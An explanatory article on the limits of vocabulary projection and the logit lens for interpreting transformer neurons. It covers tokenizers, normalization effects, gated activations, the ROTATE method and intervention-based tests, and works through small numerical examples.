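# Limits of vocabulary projection for interpreting neurons across scripts and tokenizers

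## Tokens, the residual stream and the logit lens

Vocabulary projection is a technique for interpreting the vectors inside a language model, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. At the end of its computation, the model multiplies its final vector by a large matrix to give each entry in its vocabulary a score. Entries with higher scores are more likely to come next in the text. In vocabulary projection, researchers multiply a vector from elsewhere in the model by the same matrix and read off the highest-scoring entries. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, includes an example of a vector whose list contains "press", "news" and "media". A reader might infer that the vector has something to do with journalism.

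The procedure takes one matrix multiplication and needs no labelled data, which largely explains its popularity. It is less clear that the conclusion follows, because the entries on the list are tokens, which often are not words, and because training fits the matrix to the last vector, not to the intermediate ones.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A token is one entry in the vocabulary that a model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. The tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model.

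Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and fell back on a dictionary for other words. Byte pair encoding instead starts by splitting every word in a body of text into characters and adding an end-of-word marker. It then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each round adds one symbol, so the designer sets the vocabulary size by choosing the number of rounds.

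On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", byte-pair encoding first merges "r" with the end-of-word marker, then forms "lo", then "low", then "er" with the end marker. The tokenizer then splits "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er". This split matches the word's morphemes, but partly by luck, since the procedure considers only frequency. The vocabulary that Sennrich and colleagues built from real text also contained "safeguar", left over from forming "safeguard".

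A common English word therefore usually ends up as one token and a rarer one as several. How common it has to be depends on the size of the vocabulary, which varies widely between models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) counts how many words from three public English word lists are exactly one token, and reports about 7,500 for models of the GPT-2 family and about 28,000 for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

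A popular rule of thumb, repeated in *The Life of a Token* (2026), is that one token equals three quarters of an English word. The ratio depends heavily on how common the word is. For the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) measured well above 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most frequent English words, but only 0.35 to 0.45, or two to three tokens per word, on words drawn at random from the lexical database WordNet. Tokens can also be longer than a word. Sennrich and colleagues did not let merges cross word boundaries, but *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) drops that restriction, and its tokenizer needs 6% fewer tokens for English than GPT-4o's with a vocabulary of the same size.

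Vocabulary projection can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". No token list from that model can therefore contain the word as one entry, whatever the projected vector encodes.

### One token's way through a transformer

Lincroft and colleagues teach beginners with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model completes with "Rome". We can follow the prompt's last token, "of", through a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

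The model first looks up a row of numbers for "of" in a matrix called the input embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), the row has 1,600 numbers. This row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output. At this point the vector holds little more than the token's identity.

Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention block computes a weighted mixture of material from the residual streams at this position and at all earlier ones, never later ones. Only through attention can the vector at "of" take up anything about the Colosseum. The MLP block, or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The hidden units between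 the two matrices are the neurons. With x for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out some normalization steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write layer l roughly as follows:

```
x_mid = x_(l-1) + Attention_l(x_(l-1) and the vectors at earlier positions)
x_l   = x_mid   + MLP_l(x_mid)
```

Since both steps only add, the vector after the last layer is the input embedding plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers around this sum. Whatever one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

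Three operations turn the final vector into a prediction. First, normalization brings the vector to a standard scale. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, W_U, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, or logit, it multiplies the token's row by the normalized vector entry by entry and adds up the products (an inner product). Finally, the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to one.

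```
z   = W_U · Norm(x_L)
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... )
```

In the example, "Rome" has the highest probability. The model predicts the next token at every position, not only the last. To generate longer text, it appends one token to the input and runs again.

### Reading the vector early

In the 2020 LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied these last operations to vectors from the middle of GPT-2. The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "GPT-3, an", early top-scoring tokens included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at one layer and "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive", at later layers. The abstract follows "model with 175" with "billion", but an intermediate layer ranked "million" first and the final layer ranked a comma first.

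The general trend ran from nonsense in some very early layers, through words of the right part of speech or register, to guesses close to the final one. In most cases the model's eventual top token already ranked high by the middle of the network. nostalgebraist named the method the logit lens. Next to the model's own computation it looks like this:

```
model:       z = W_U · Norm(x_l + everything that later layers add)
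logit lens:  z = W_U · Norm(x_l)
```

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the second line from the first by setting the later additions to zero. *U-Space* (2026) describes the same step as treating the layers in between as the identity, the map that leaves every vector unchanged.

The lens therefore assumes that one can read an intermediate vector in the final layer's coordinates. The architecture does not guarantee this, as nostalgebraist showed with a counterexample in the original post. Each layer of a model could first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way, with every later layer working on the rotated version. Such a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and produce the same text, but its intermediate vectors would decode to nonsense.

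Why does GPT-2 not do this? The post offers two reasons. A layer adds to its input, so leaving the vector alone is the easiest thing for it to learn, and that tends to keep the coordinates fixed. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The author was not fully satisfied with this story. It predicts a gradual handover from the input token to the predicted one, whereas in the readouts the input token dropped sharply right after the first layer. (Readers then suggested measuring the distance from the input instead of from the output, and the drop looked smaller, though it did not go away.)

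So the assumption has to be tested for each model and layer. It held up reasonably well in GPT-2 but, as Belrose and colleagues report, failed in several later models. Researchers still use the plain lens, but more carefully. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses it only on a model's last ten layers, on the grounds that training never prepares intermediate vectors for the unembedding. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues insert an estimated correction, the Jacobian lens, between the intermediate vector and the unembedding.

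A vector can also carry information that the lens does not rank near the top. One of nostalgebraist's prompts repeated a phrase so that the rare word "plasma" had to come next. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, so the word must have been available somewhere in the model, but "plasma" ranked low in the readout at the last position until the very last layers. The post calls the method a lens because it shows only some of what is going on.

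### A projection in two dimensions

To make the arithmetic easier to see, suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions and its vocabulary has four tokens: "dog", "cat", 犬 (the Han character for "dog") and "the". Ignoring normalization, we project the vector (2, −1) onto this vocabulary.

| Token | Unembedding row | Inner product with (2, −1) | Score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
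| dog | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| cat | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 犬 | (0.8, 0) | 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| the | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 | −1 | 0.02 |

The token list is "dog", "cat", 犬, and a researcher would probably label the vector "pets" or "dog". The row for 犬 points in exactly the same direction as the row for "dog" and scores lower only because it is shorter. This puts it behind "cat", whose row points in a slightly different direction. Because the order depends partly on row length and not on language, it does not rank the tokens by meaning or show that the vector is more English than Japanese.

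The label also omits the vector's second coordinate. Projecting (2, 0) instead gives scores of 2, 1.8, 1.6 and 0, so the top three tokens come out in the same order. The −1 in the second coordinate mainly affects the lowest score, that of "the". In a real model, the full set of scores usually determines the vector because there are many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2's unembedding, for example, has 50,257 rows in 1,600 dimensions. But people tend to look at only the top ten or so tokens, and ten scores are not enough to determine the vector.

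Rotation distorts the readout more. Rotating (2, −1) by 90 degrees gives (1, 2). The scores are now 1 for "dog", 1.1 for "cat", 0.8 for 犬 and 2 for "the", so "the" ranks first. If a later layer reverses the rotation, the model's output does not change, and only the middle layer's readout is wrong. Elhage and colleagues describe a different, harmless case, where rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that touches it, including the unembedding, leaves all inner products the same. The individual coordinates of a residual stream therefore have no meaning of their own, and a readout depends on the vector's inner products with the unembedding rows.

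### What goes into the projection

The formula accepts any vector of the right length, and the literature uses it on objects that differ a good deal from one another.

The logit lens proper projects a whole hidden state, which is the residual stream at one layer and one position. This state is specific to a prompt and is the sum of everything the model has added up to that layer. The resulting token list can sometimes, but not always, be read as an unfinished prediction. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues project the layer 20 state at the word "Tower", and the list ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower", so the list seems to reflect what the model has retrieved about the tower rather than what it will output next.

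A neuron's value vector is the set of weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Training fixes these weights, so they are the same for every prompt. Projecting the vector gives the neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output scores if no later layer reacts and the final normalization is ignored. The projection does not show when the neuron is active or how strongly, so the softmax probabilities mean little here. Doubling the toy vector to (4, −2) raises the probability of "dog" from 0.41 to 0.50 without changing the vector's direction or the token ranking. The neuron is also one small term in a very large sum. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would give the largest GPT-2 about 300,000 neurons over its 48 layers. Zhang and colleagues add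 that the assumption of shared coordinates may be less accurate for components inside a layer than for the residual stream itself.

Researchers also project directions found by other means, such as subtracting the average hidden state on one set of prompts from the average on another. Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break hidden states into many rarely active features, supply directions as well. Zhang and colleagues show one such feature whose highest-scoring tokens include "Food" and "food". These directions may not match any single neuron, and the model may never produce them in isolation. When a direction comes from a subtraction, its sign depends on which average the researcher subtracted. Reversing the toy vector to (−2, 1), for example, puts "the" first and "dog" last. The lowest-scoring tokens therefore matter as much as the highest-scoring ones, and *The Assistant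 Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which reads its directions through the Jacobian lens, reports both.

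## The list of tokens that a neuron promotes

A value vector has an advantage over a direction that a researcher found by subtraction, because the model adds the value vector to the residual stream every time the neuron is active. The architecture therefore determines, at least roughly, what the vector's token list means, though the final normalization and, in most recent models, the sign of the activation complicate this.

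### From an MLP layer to a token list

Let k_i be the input weights of neuron i and v_i its value vector. The neuron's activation m_i is f(k_i · x), where x is the layer's normalized input and f is the nonlinear function. The second matrix of the MLP adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, and multiplying the sum by the unembedding gives one set of scores per neuron:

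```
MLP(x)       = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n + b
W_U · MLP(x) = m_1 (W_U · v_1) + m_2 (W_U · v_2) + ... + m_n (W_U · v_n) + W_U · b
```

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the first line to a memory lookup. The layer matches its input against the keys k_i and returns a sum of the values v_i, each weighted by how well its key matched. The paper leaves out the bias b, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. This bias is the same for every input and does not belong to any neuron.

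The second line justifies the token list. W_U · v_i is a fixed set of scores, one per token, and the input changes only m_i, the single number that multiplies them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls the fixed numbers static scores and m_i the dynamic coefficient. Because the softmax exponentiates, a neuron with activation 2 multiplies the unnormalized probability of a token with static score 0.5 by e, about 2.7, and that of a token with static score −0.5 by about 0.37. The order of the tokens is the same for any positive activation, so a researcher can print the list without running the model on any text.

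This is only the direct effect; measuring how later layers react takes an intervention.

### What the final normalization changes

The sum above is exact for the MLP's output, but the model normalizes the residual stream before multiplying it by the unembedding. In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, suppose the residual stream would be (0, 4) without a neuron, the neuron adds (3, 0), and normalization divides a vector by its length. Without the neuron, the normalized vector is (0, 1), which gives "dog" a score of 0 and "the" a score of 1. With it, the vector is (3, 4) divided by 5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.8. The neuron lowers the score of "the" by 0.2 even though its static score for "the" is zero, because it makes the vector longer, and normalization then shrinks the contribution of everything else in the residual stream.

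Researchers usually deal with this by treating the divisor from the actual run as a constant. In the toy case that gives +0.6 for "dog", which is right, and 0 for "the", which is wrong. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. On average the shortcut missed the true direct effect on the correct next token by 49% of that effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, which made its predictions slightly worse, and the error fell to zero. They did not measure the error for single neurons. The relative error would not disappear just because a neuron usually adds a much shorter vector than an attention head, since the change in the divisor shrinks along with the contribution.

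*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a small set of neurons that act mainly through the final LayerNorm, making the whole next-token distribution flatter or sharper. A list of the tokens these neurons promote would not reveal this function. Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive in the models without LayerNorm.

The order of the tokens in the list is more reliable than the size of their scores. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector in GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm and compared the top 30 tokens. The average overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists, was 64.5%, or about 23 shared tokens out of 30. Random vectors had almost no overlap. Dividing by a positive number cannot reorder tokens, so the differences must come from the other steps of LayerNorm,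 such as subtracting the mean.

### The first annotated lists

The two papers by Geva and different colleagues established token lists as a way to read neurons, and both used English text. The 2020 paper studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. To interpret the keys, human annotators read the texts that activated each neuron most, and they found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 sampled neurons. For the value vectors, Geva and colleagues checked automatically whether the top token on each list matched the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly.

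In layers 1 to 10, the top token almost never passed this test. From layer 11 the agreement rose, up to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from picking a token at random, but the top token still failed for more than 95% of neurons. Some neurons did much better. One in layer 15 has "part" at the top of its list, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, such as one ending "owing in large". As the paper suggests, the lower layers may use different coordinates from the unembedding.

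A single neuron's list also does not predict its layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any neuron in the layer.

In 2022, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer GPT-2, and asked graduate students in natural language processing to look for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. A pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. The students could label a pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, for the Wikipedia model only, as names. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top of its list.

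| Share of top-30 tokens matched to some concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs, without stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These figures are percentages of tokens, not the share of neurons with a clear meaning. The second row matters most for anyone who reads such lists, because people matched 16% of the tokens from random vectors in GPT-2 to some pattern, more than two fifths of the rate for real vectors. The gap is proportionally much wider for semantic concepts alone, at 4% for random vectors against 24.9% for real ones.

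The Wikipedia model has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, and the instructions to its annotators began with "a list of 30 words in English". GPT-2's vocabulary includes many word fragments. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison does not show that the tokenizer caused GPT-2's lower score. But the paper lists fragments among the reasons annotators probably missed patterns, and it warns that the method's success may depend on the tokenizer. Neither paper tested how annotators would handle a list in several scripts.

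### Gated neurons and the sign of the activation

The Wikipedia model uses the activation function ReLU, which never returns a negative number. Its neurons therefore promote the tokens at the top of their list and suppress those at the bottom. GPT-2 uses GeLU, which returns slightly negative numbers for some inputs, and Geva and colleagues found negative activations among the ten largest contributions in a layer.

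Even when a neuron's activations are mostly positive, the bottom of the list can be the informative end. Gurnee and colleagues show a GPT-2 neuron that lowers the scores of year tokens (integers between 1700 and 2050). They found many neurons that suppress a set of tokens in the late layers, typically somewhat after the neurons that promote one.

Newer models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use gated MLPs, in which every neuron has two sets of input weights. With g_i for the gate weights and k_i for the other set, the activation in most of them is:

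```
m_i = Swish(g_i · x) × (k_i · x)
```

Swish(a) is close to a when a is large and positive, close to zero when a is strongly negative, and slightly negative when a is moderately negative. (Gemma uses GeLU instead, which has a similar shape.) A strong activation usually requires a large positive gate, but the second factor can have either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both k_i and v_i leaves the model's behavior unchanged, because the activation and the value vector both change sign and their product stays the same. The reversal also turns the token list upside down, so the value vector alone cannot show which end of the list a gated neuron promotes.

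For example, a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B promotes "when" only if its activation is negative, so "when" sits at the bottom of its list. According to Gerstner and Schütze, this happens if the residual stream contains time-related tokens but not yet "when". Many of the strongest cases occur on the word "at" where "once" should come next.

A second neuron has forms of "again" at the bottom of its list. When its activation is positive, it suppresses them, often where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". But after a word like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate and the activation are both slightly negative, so the neuron promotes "again".

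Finding the dominant sign requires running the model on text. Gerstner and Schütze used 20 million tokens from OLMo's training data. For many of the neurons they examined, the largest activation of one sign was much larger than the largest of the other. They had picked six neurons with unusually clear token lists, all in the last few layers, so it is uncertain how common this imbalance is among typical neurons.

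Input weights can mislead in a similar way. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, multiplied the input weights k_i of Llama 3.1 8B by the unembedding and found a neuron in the last layer whose list featured "California". When Davies fixed this neuron's activation at a strongly negative value, the model's probability for "California" after the prompt "I live in" rose to about 1. This is consistent with Gerstner and Schütze's finding, across 12 gated models, that a neuron's k_i and v_i tend to point in similar directions in the early-middle layers and in opposing directions in the last few. A late neuron that responds to "California" may well have "California" at the bottom of its output list.

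### Mixed lists and vocabulary kurtosis

Many lists have no single theme, because neurons often take part in several unrelated concepts (they are polysemantic). Projection is linear, so if a value vector is the sum of two directions a and b, each token's score is its score from a plus its score from b. Suppose a raises twenty animal words by 3 and b raises twenty legal terms by 2.9. Small differences between tokens will then mix the two groups in the list. If b raises the legal terms by only 2, the top twenty tokens will all be animal words, and a researcher who reads no further will label the neuron "animals" and miss the legal terms.

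A researcher can also look at the shape of all the scores at once. Vocabulary kurtosis treats the scores that a vector gives to the whole vocabulary as a statistical distribution and measures how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values:

```
kurtosis(z) = average of ((z_t − mean) / standard deviation)^4 over all tokens t, minus 3
```

Subtracting 3 gives the bell curve a kurtosis of zero. If one token in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. With ten such tokens in a hundred, it drops to about 5, and if half the tokens score 1 and the other half score −1, it is −2. Skewness uses the third power, which keeps the sign, so it shows whether the extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low. Gurnee and colleagues computed the kurtosis of neurons' output weights against the unembedding for GPT-2, and Gerstner and Schütze used kurtosis to choose the neurons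 for their case studies.

Kurtosis is calculated from the tokens' scores without regard to their meaning, so ten animal words and ten unrelated fragments with the same scores give the same number. Whether high kurtosis goes with a single concept is therefore an empirical question. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) offers two pieces of evidence. First, it compares neurons that other researchers had identified as encoding one concept each with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This comparison is a little circular, because the concept neurons were noticed partly for their coherent vocabulary projections. Second, kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B starts near zero and rises sharply early in training, so it reflects something that the model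 learns.

### ROTATE

If a mixed vector blends several sharply peaked ones, it should be possible to search for those component vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues do this with ROTATE, a method that takes a single weight vector w (the gate weights, the other input weights or the value vector) and needs no text.

1. Draw a random vector h and build the matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², known as a Householder reflection. It mirrors w in the plane perpendicular to h, which changes the direction and keeps the length. With h = (0, 1), the toy vector (2, −1) becomes (2, 1).
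2. Multiply the result, v, by the unembedding to get a score for every token, and set the scores of any masked tokens to zero.
3. Compute the loss −λ · log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards a peaked list and the second penalizes v for straying from w, with λ setting the balance.
4. Adjust h by gradient descent, for at most 3,000 steps, and store the final v as a "vocabulary channel".
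5. Mask every token whose score lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, then start again with a new h.

The name is slightly inaccurate because the method uses a reflection, which is not a rotation. One reflection can turn a vector into any other of the same length, so the method in effect searches all directions, and only the cosine term ties the result to the neuron. Composing two reflections, which gives a rotation, made practically no difference.

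Without masking, repeated runs kept finding the same direction, and 20 rounds on neurons from Gemma-2-2B-it accounted for only 19% of the original vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. Avrahamy and colleagues also mask some under-trained tokens from the start, because their extreme embeddings draw the search toward them even though they carry no meaning. Four runs with different random seeds recovered largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

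For the evaluation, they sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing layers where they expected the projection to work well. They ran 50 rounds per weight vector. The search itself uses no data, but a language model then described each channel using its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most, drawn from two million tokens of the Pile, a large and mainly English text collection.

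The faithfulness test checks whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that do not, and a channel passes if the first set activates the neuron significantly more than the second. The baselines split the same weights using features from sparse autoencoders, labelled in two ways.

| Share of channels that pass | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
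|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features, same labelling method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder features, published labels | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE scores highest in every column, though in Gemma more than half of its channels still fail. The test is also lenient, since the random baseline passes at four times the chance rate of about 0.05 that a 5% significance threshold would suggest.

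All these scores and the main ablation result concern gate weights, which determine when a neuron is active, not what it promotes. In the ablation, removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing another channel barely changed it. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of the best-matching channel, which is the one with the largest inner product with the input.

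Avrahamy and colleagues test value vectors differently. They take a prompt that makes the model repeat words ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello;"), enlarge the value vector about 400 times to match the length of a normal embedding, insert it in place of the next word, and count which tokens the model generates. Removing a channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that frequency by 14% to 24% on average, with a very wide spread. The channels are evidently separable parts of the vector. But a model never receives a value vector as a word in normal use, so the test doesn't show how much each channel matters when the neuron is active in running text.

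The same paper tests the plain token list with a baseline that takes the top 50 tokens of the raw projection as one channel, masks them, takes the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 gate neurons from Gemma, this baseline reached a faithfulness of 0.10, below the random baseline. In a second test, in which a judge tries to pick the right description out of five, it scored 4%, where guessing gives 20%. These results count against reading further and further down a list more than against reading the first 50 tokens, since all the other channels in this baseline come from lower ranks.

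ROTATE's channels contain tokens that are too far down the raw list to find by scrolling. For the same number of Gemma gate neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens fell outside the top 200 of the raw list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. The paper does not check whether value vectors behave similarly. If they do, a token can rank high in one channel and still get hardly any direct push from the neuron, because the model always adds the whole vector and the token is in the middle of that vector's list.

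The method is especially useful for one Gemma neuron. Its positive activations occur in technical text about negation and comparison, and its negative ones in phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One of its output channels has positive skewness, with "negative" and "positive" at the top. Others have negative skewness, with "wasn't" and "didn't", or words for "until" in several languages, at the bottom. The neuron promotes these bottom tokens when its activation is negative. It therefore has both complications described in this section, a mixed list and a sign that depends on the input.

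### From fifty tokens to one label

To turn a token list into an interpretation, a person or a model has to describe what the tokens have in common, and that description adds information that was not in the vector.

In the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, annotation took 8.5 minutes per list. Annotators of the Wikipedia model saw a short dictionary or encyclopedia entry next to each word, but some entries were unhelpful, such as the one for "hind", which described a spotted fish. In the only fully annotated list printed in the paper, the annotator assigned 24 of the 30 tokens to "positions/directions", including "Then", "lead" and "upperparts". The annotator put three more under "naming", although the instructions set a minimum of four tokens per pattern. These choices are reasonable, but another annotator could have chosen "before and after" for much of the same list. The paper also gives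 "villages in Europe near rivers" as an example of a pattern that only someone with the right background knowledge would notice.

The human annotators could leave tokens unmatched. Avrahamy and colleagues give a language model less freedom to do this when they prompt it to merge channel labels into one description of a neuron. They ask for common themes in at most 50 words and forbid vague phrases. If the channels are truly diverse, the model should name the two or three most prominent patterns, and it has no instruction to answer that the channels share nothing.

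Descriptions made this way did well against two rival methods when a language model judged which of two descriptions better fit an activating text. On moderately activating texts, they won 63% to 69% of comparisons against labels based only on activating texts. This may be partly because a description that names many themes has more chances to fit a given text, even when its main theme does not. In one example, the activating text was a piece of C++ code about host names, but both descriptions associated the Llama neuron mainly with sleep. The judge chose the ROTATE description, which also listed bursting, hanging and "code snippets related to filtering operations on arrays".

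The same paper compares labels made with and without raw token lists. For 20 Llama neurons, a language model described the neuron either from its 20 most activating texts alone or from those texts plus the top 50 tokens of its two input vectors. The descriptions that drew on the token lists had a higher win rate for positive activations (67.5% against 57.5%) but a lower one for negative activations (47.1% against 61.8%). The token lists may not have caused the lower rate, because the sample was small and the two versions also differed in whether they described positive and negative activations separately.

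## Testing a token list by intervention

A token list leaves out the effects a neuron has through later layers. To include them, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and run the rest of the model.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose a researcher changes the activation of a neuron with value vector v from m to m′ at some position. This changes the residual stream there by (m′ − m)v. Let x_L be the final vector of the original run and x_L′ the final vector after every later layer has recomputed its output.

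```
direct effect = W_U · Norm(x_L + (m′ − m) v) − W_U · Norm(x_L)
total effect  = W_U · Norm(x_L′)             − W_U · Norm(x_L)
```

To measure the direct effect, we freeze the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks at their original values. If we also freeze the divisor s of the final normalization and ignore LayerNorm's mean subtraction, the direct effect is (m′ − m)/s times W_U · v, which is the neuron's static scores multiplied by a single number. Vocabulary projection therefore measures only the direct effect. At later positions the direct effect is zero, because only attention moves information between positions, but the total effect there can be large.

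For small changes in activation, calculus connects the two. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, derive the total effect as a product with one factor for each later block, leaving out normalization:

```
change in scores per unit of activation = W_U · (I + J_n) ... (I + J_2)(I + J_1) · v
```

I is the identity matrix, and n is the number of attention and MLP blocks after the neuron. J_k is the Jacobian of block k, which gives the rate at which each coordinate of the block's output changes with each coordinate of its input. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route through the later blocks. A neuron with ten layers after it has twenty later blocks, and so about a million routes. Vocabulary projection keeps only the route that skips every block. Many of the others may contribute almost nothing, so only measurement can show how much the projection misses.

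### A later layer that reverses the push

In the toy vocabulary, again without normalization, a neuron with value vector (1, 0) and activation 2 adds (2, 0) to the residual stream. Its token list begins "dog", "cat", 犬. Suppose the next layer has a second neuron with activation ReLU(a − 1), where a is the first coordinate of the residual stream. Without the first neuron, the stream is (1, 1) and the second neuron is off. With it, the stream is (3, 1) and the second neuron has activation 2. The effect on the output then depends on the second neuron's value vector.

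| Token | Direct effect | Total effect, second value vector (−1, 0) | Total effect, second value vector (−1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| cat | 1.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 犬 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third column, the later layer completely cancels the neuron's effect. In the last column, the neuron lowers the scores of all three tokens at the top of its list and raises the score of "the", which is at the bottom.

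The effect also depends on the context. If the first coordinate would be −2 without the first neuron, the neuron raises it only to 0. The second neuron then stays off, and the total effect equals the direct effect. The token list is the same in both contexts.

### What each intervention holds fixed

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution and measures the change in behavior. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over a sample of text and so removes only the part of the contribution that varies with the input. The model then recomputes only what comes after the neuron. If the probability of a listed token falls, the neuron was raising it in that prompt, relative to the replacement value. A null result is harder to interpret.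 With the second value vector at (−1, 0), ablating the first toy neuron changes no score, although the neuron is active and would affect the scores if the second one were disabled.

Activation patching copies an activation or a whole hidden state from one run of the model into another. The receiving run keeps its own prompt and all its earlier computation. If its output moves toward that of the source run, the copied value carries information that can affect the output in the new context. The model also produced this value itself in the source run, though it might never produce it in the new context.

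When researchers patch a whole hidden state into another prompt and let the model generate text, the result depends partly on that prompt. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) point out in *iLens* that attention lets the patched position gather information from the rest of the prompt, so the generated text may include information that the copied vector did not contain. Their method blocks attention to all other positions in the remaining layers but keeps the MLPs running, so whatever it reads out must come from the one vector. At the last layer, no layers remain to run, and the method is identical to the logit lens. Because an isolated run differs from the model's ordinary computation, they evaluate edits to a vector by putting the edited vector back into the full model.

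Steering means setting an activation to a chosen value, usually a high one, and observing how the output changes. It shows what a direction can do when it is strong, which may differ from what the neuron does at its usual strength. In the toy context where the second neuron is off, ablating the first neuron lowers the score of "dog" from 0 to −2, so the first neuron promotes "dog". But steering its activation from 2 to 10 raises the first coordinate to 8, which raises the second neuron's activation to 7. The second neuron's value vector, (−1.5, 0.5), then brings the score of "dog" down to −2.5. A researcher who only steered would conclude that the first neuron suppresses "dog".

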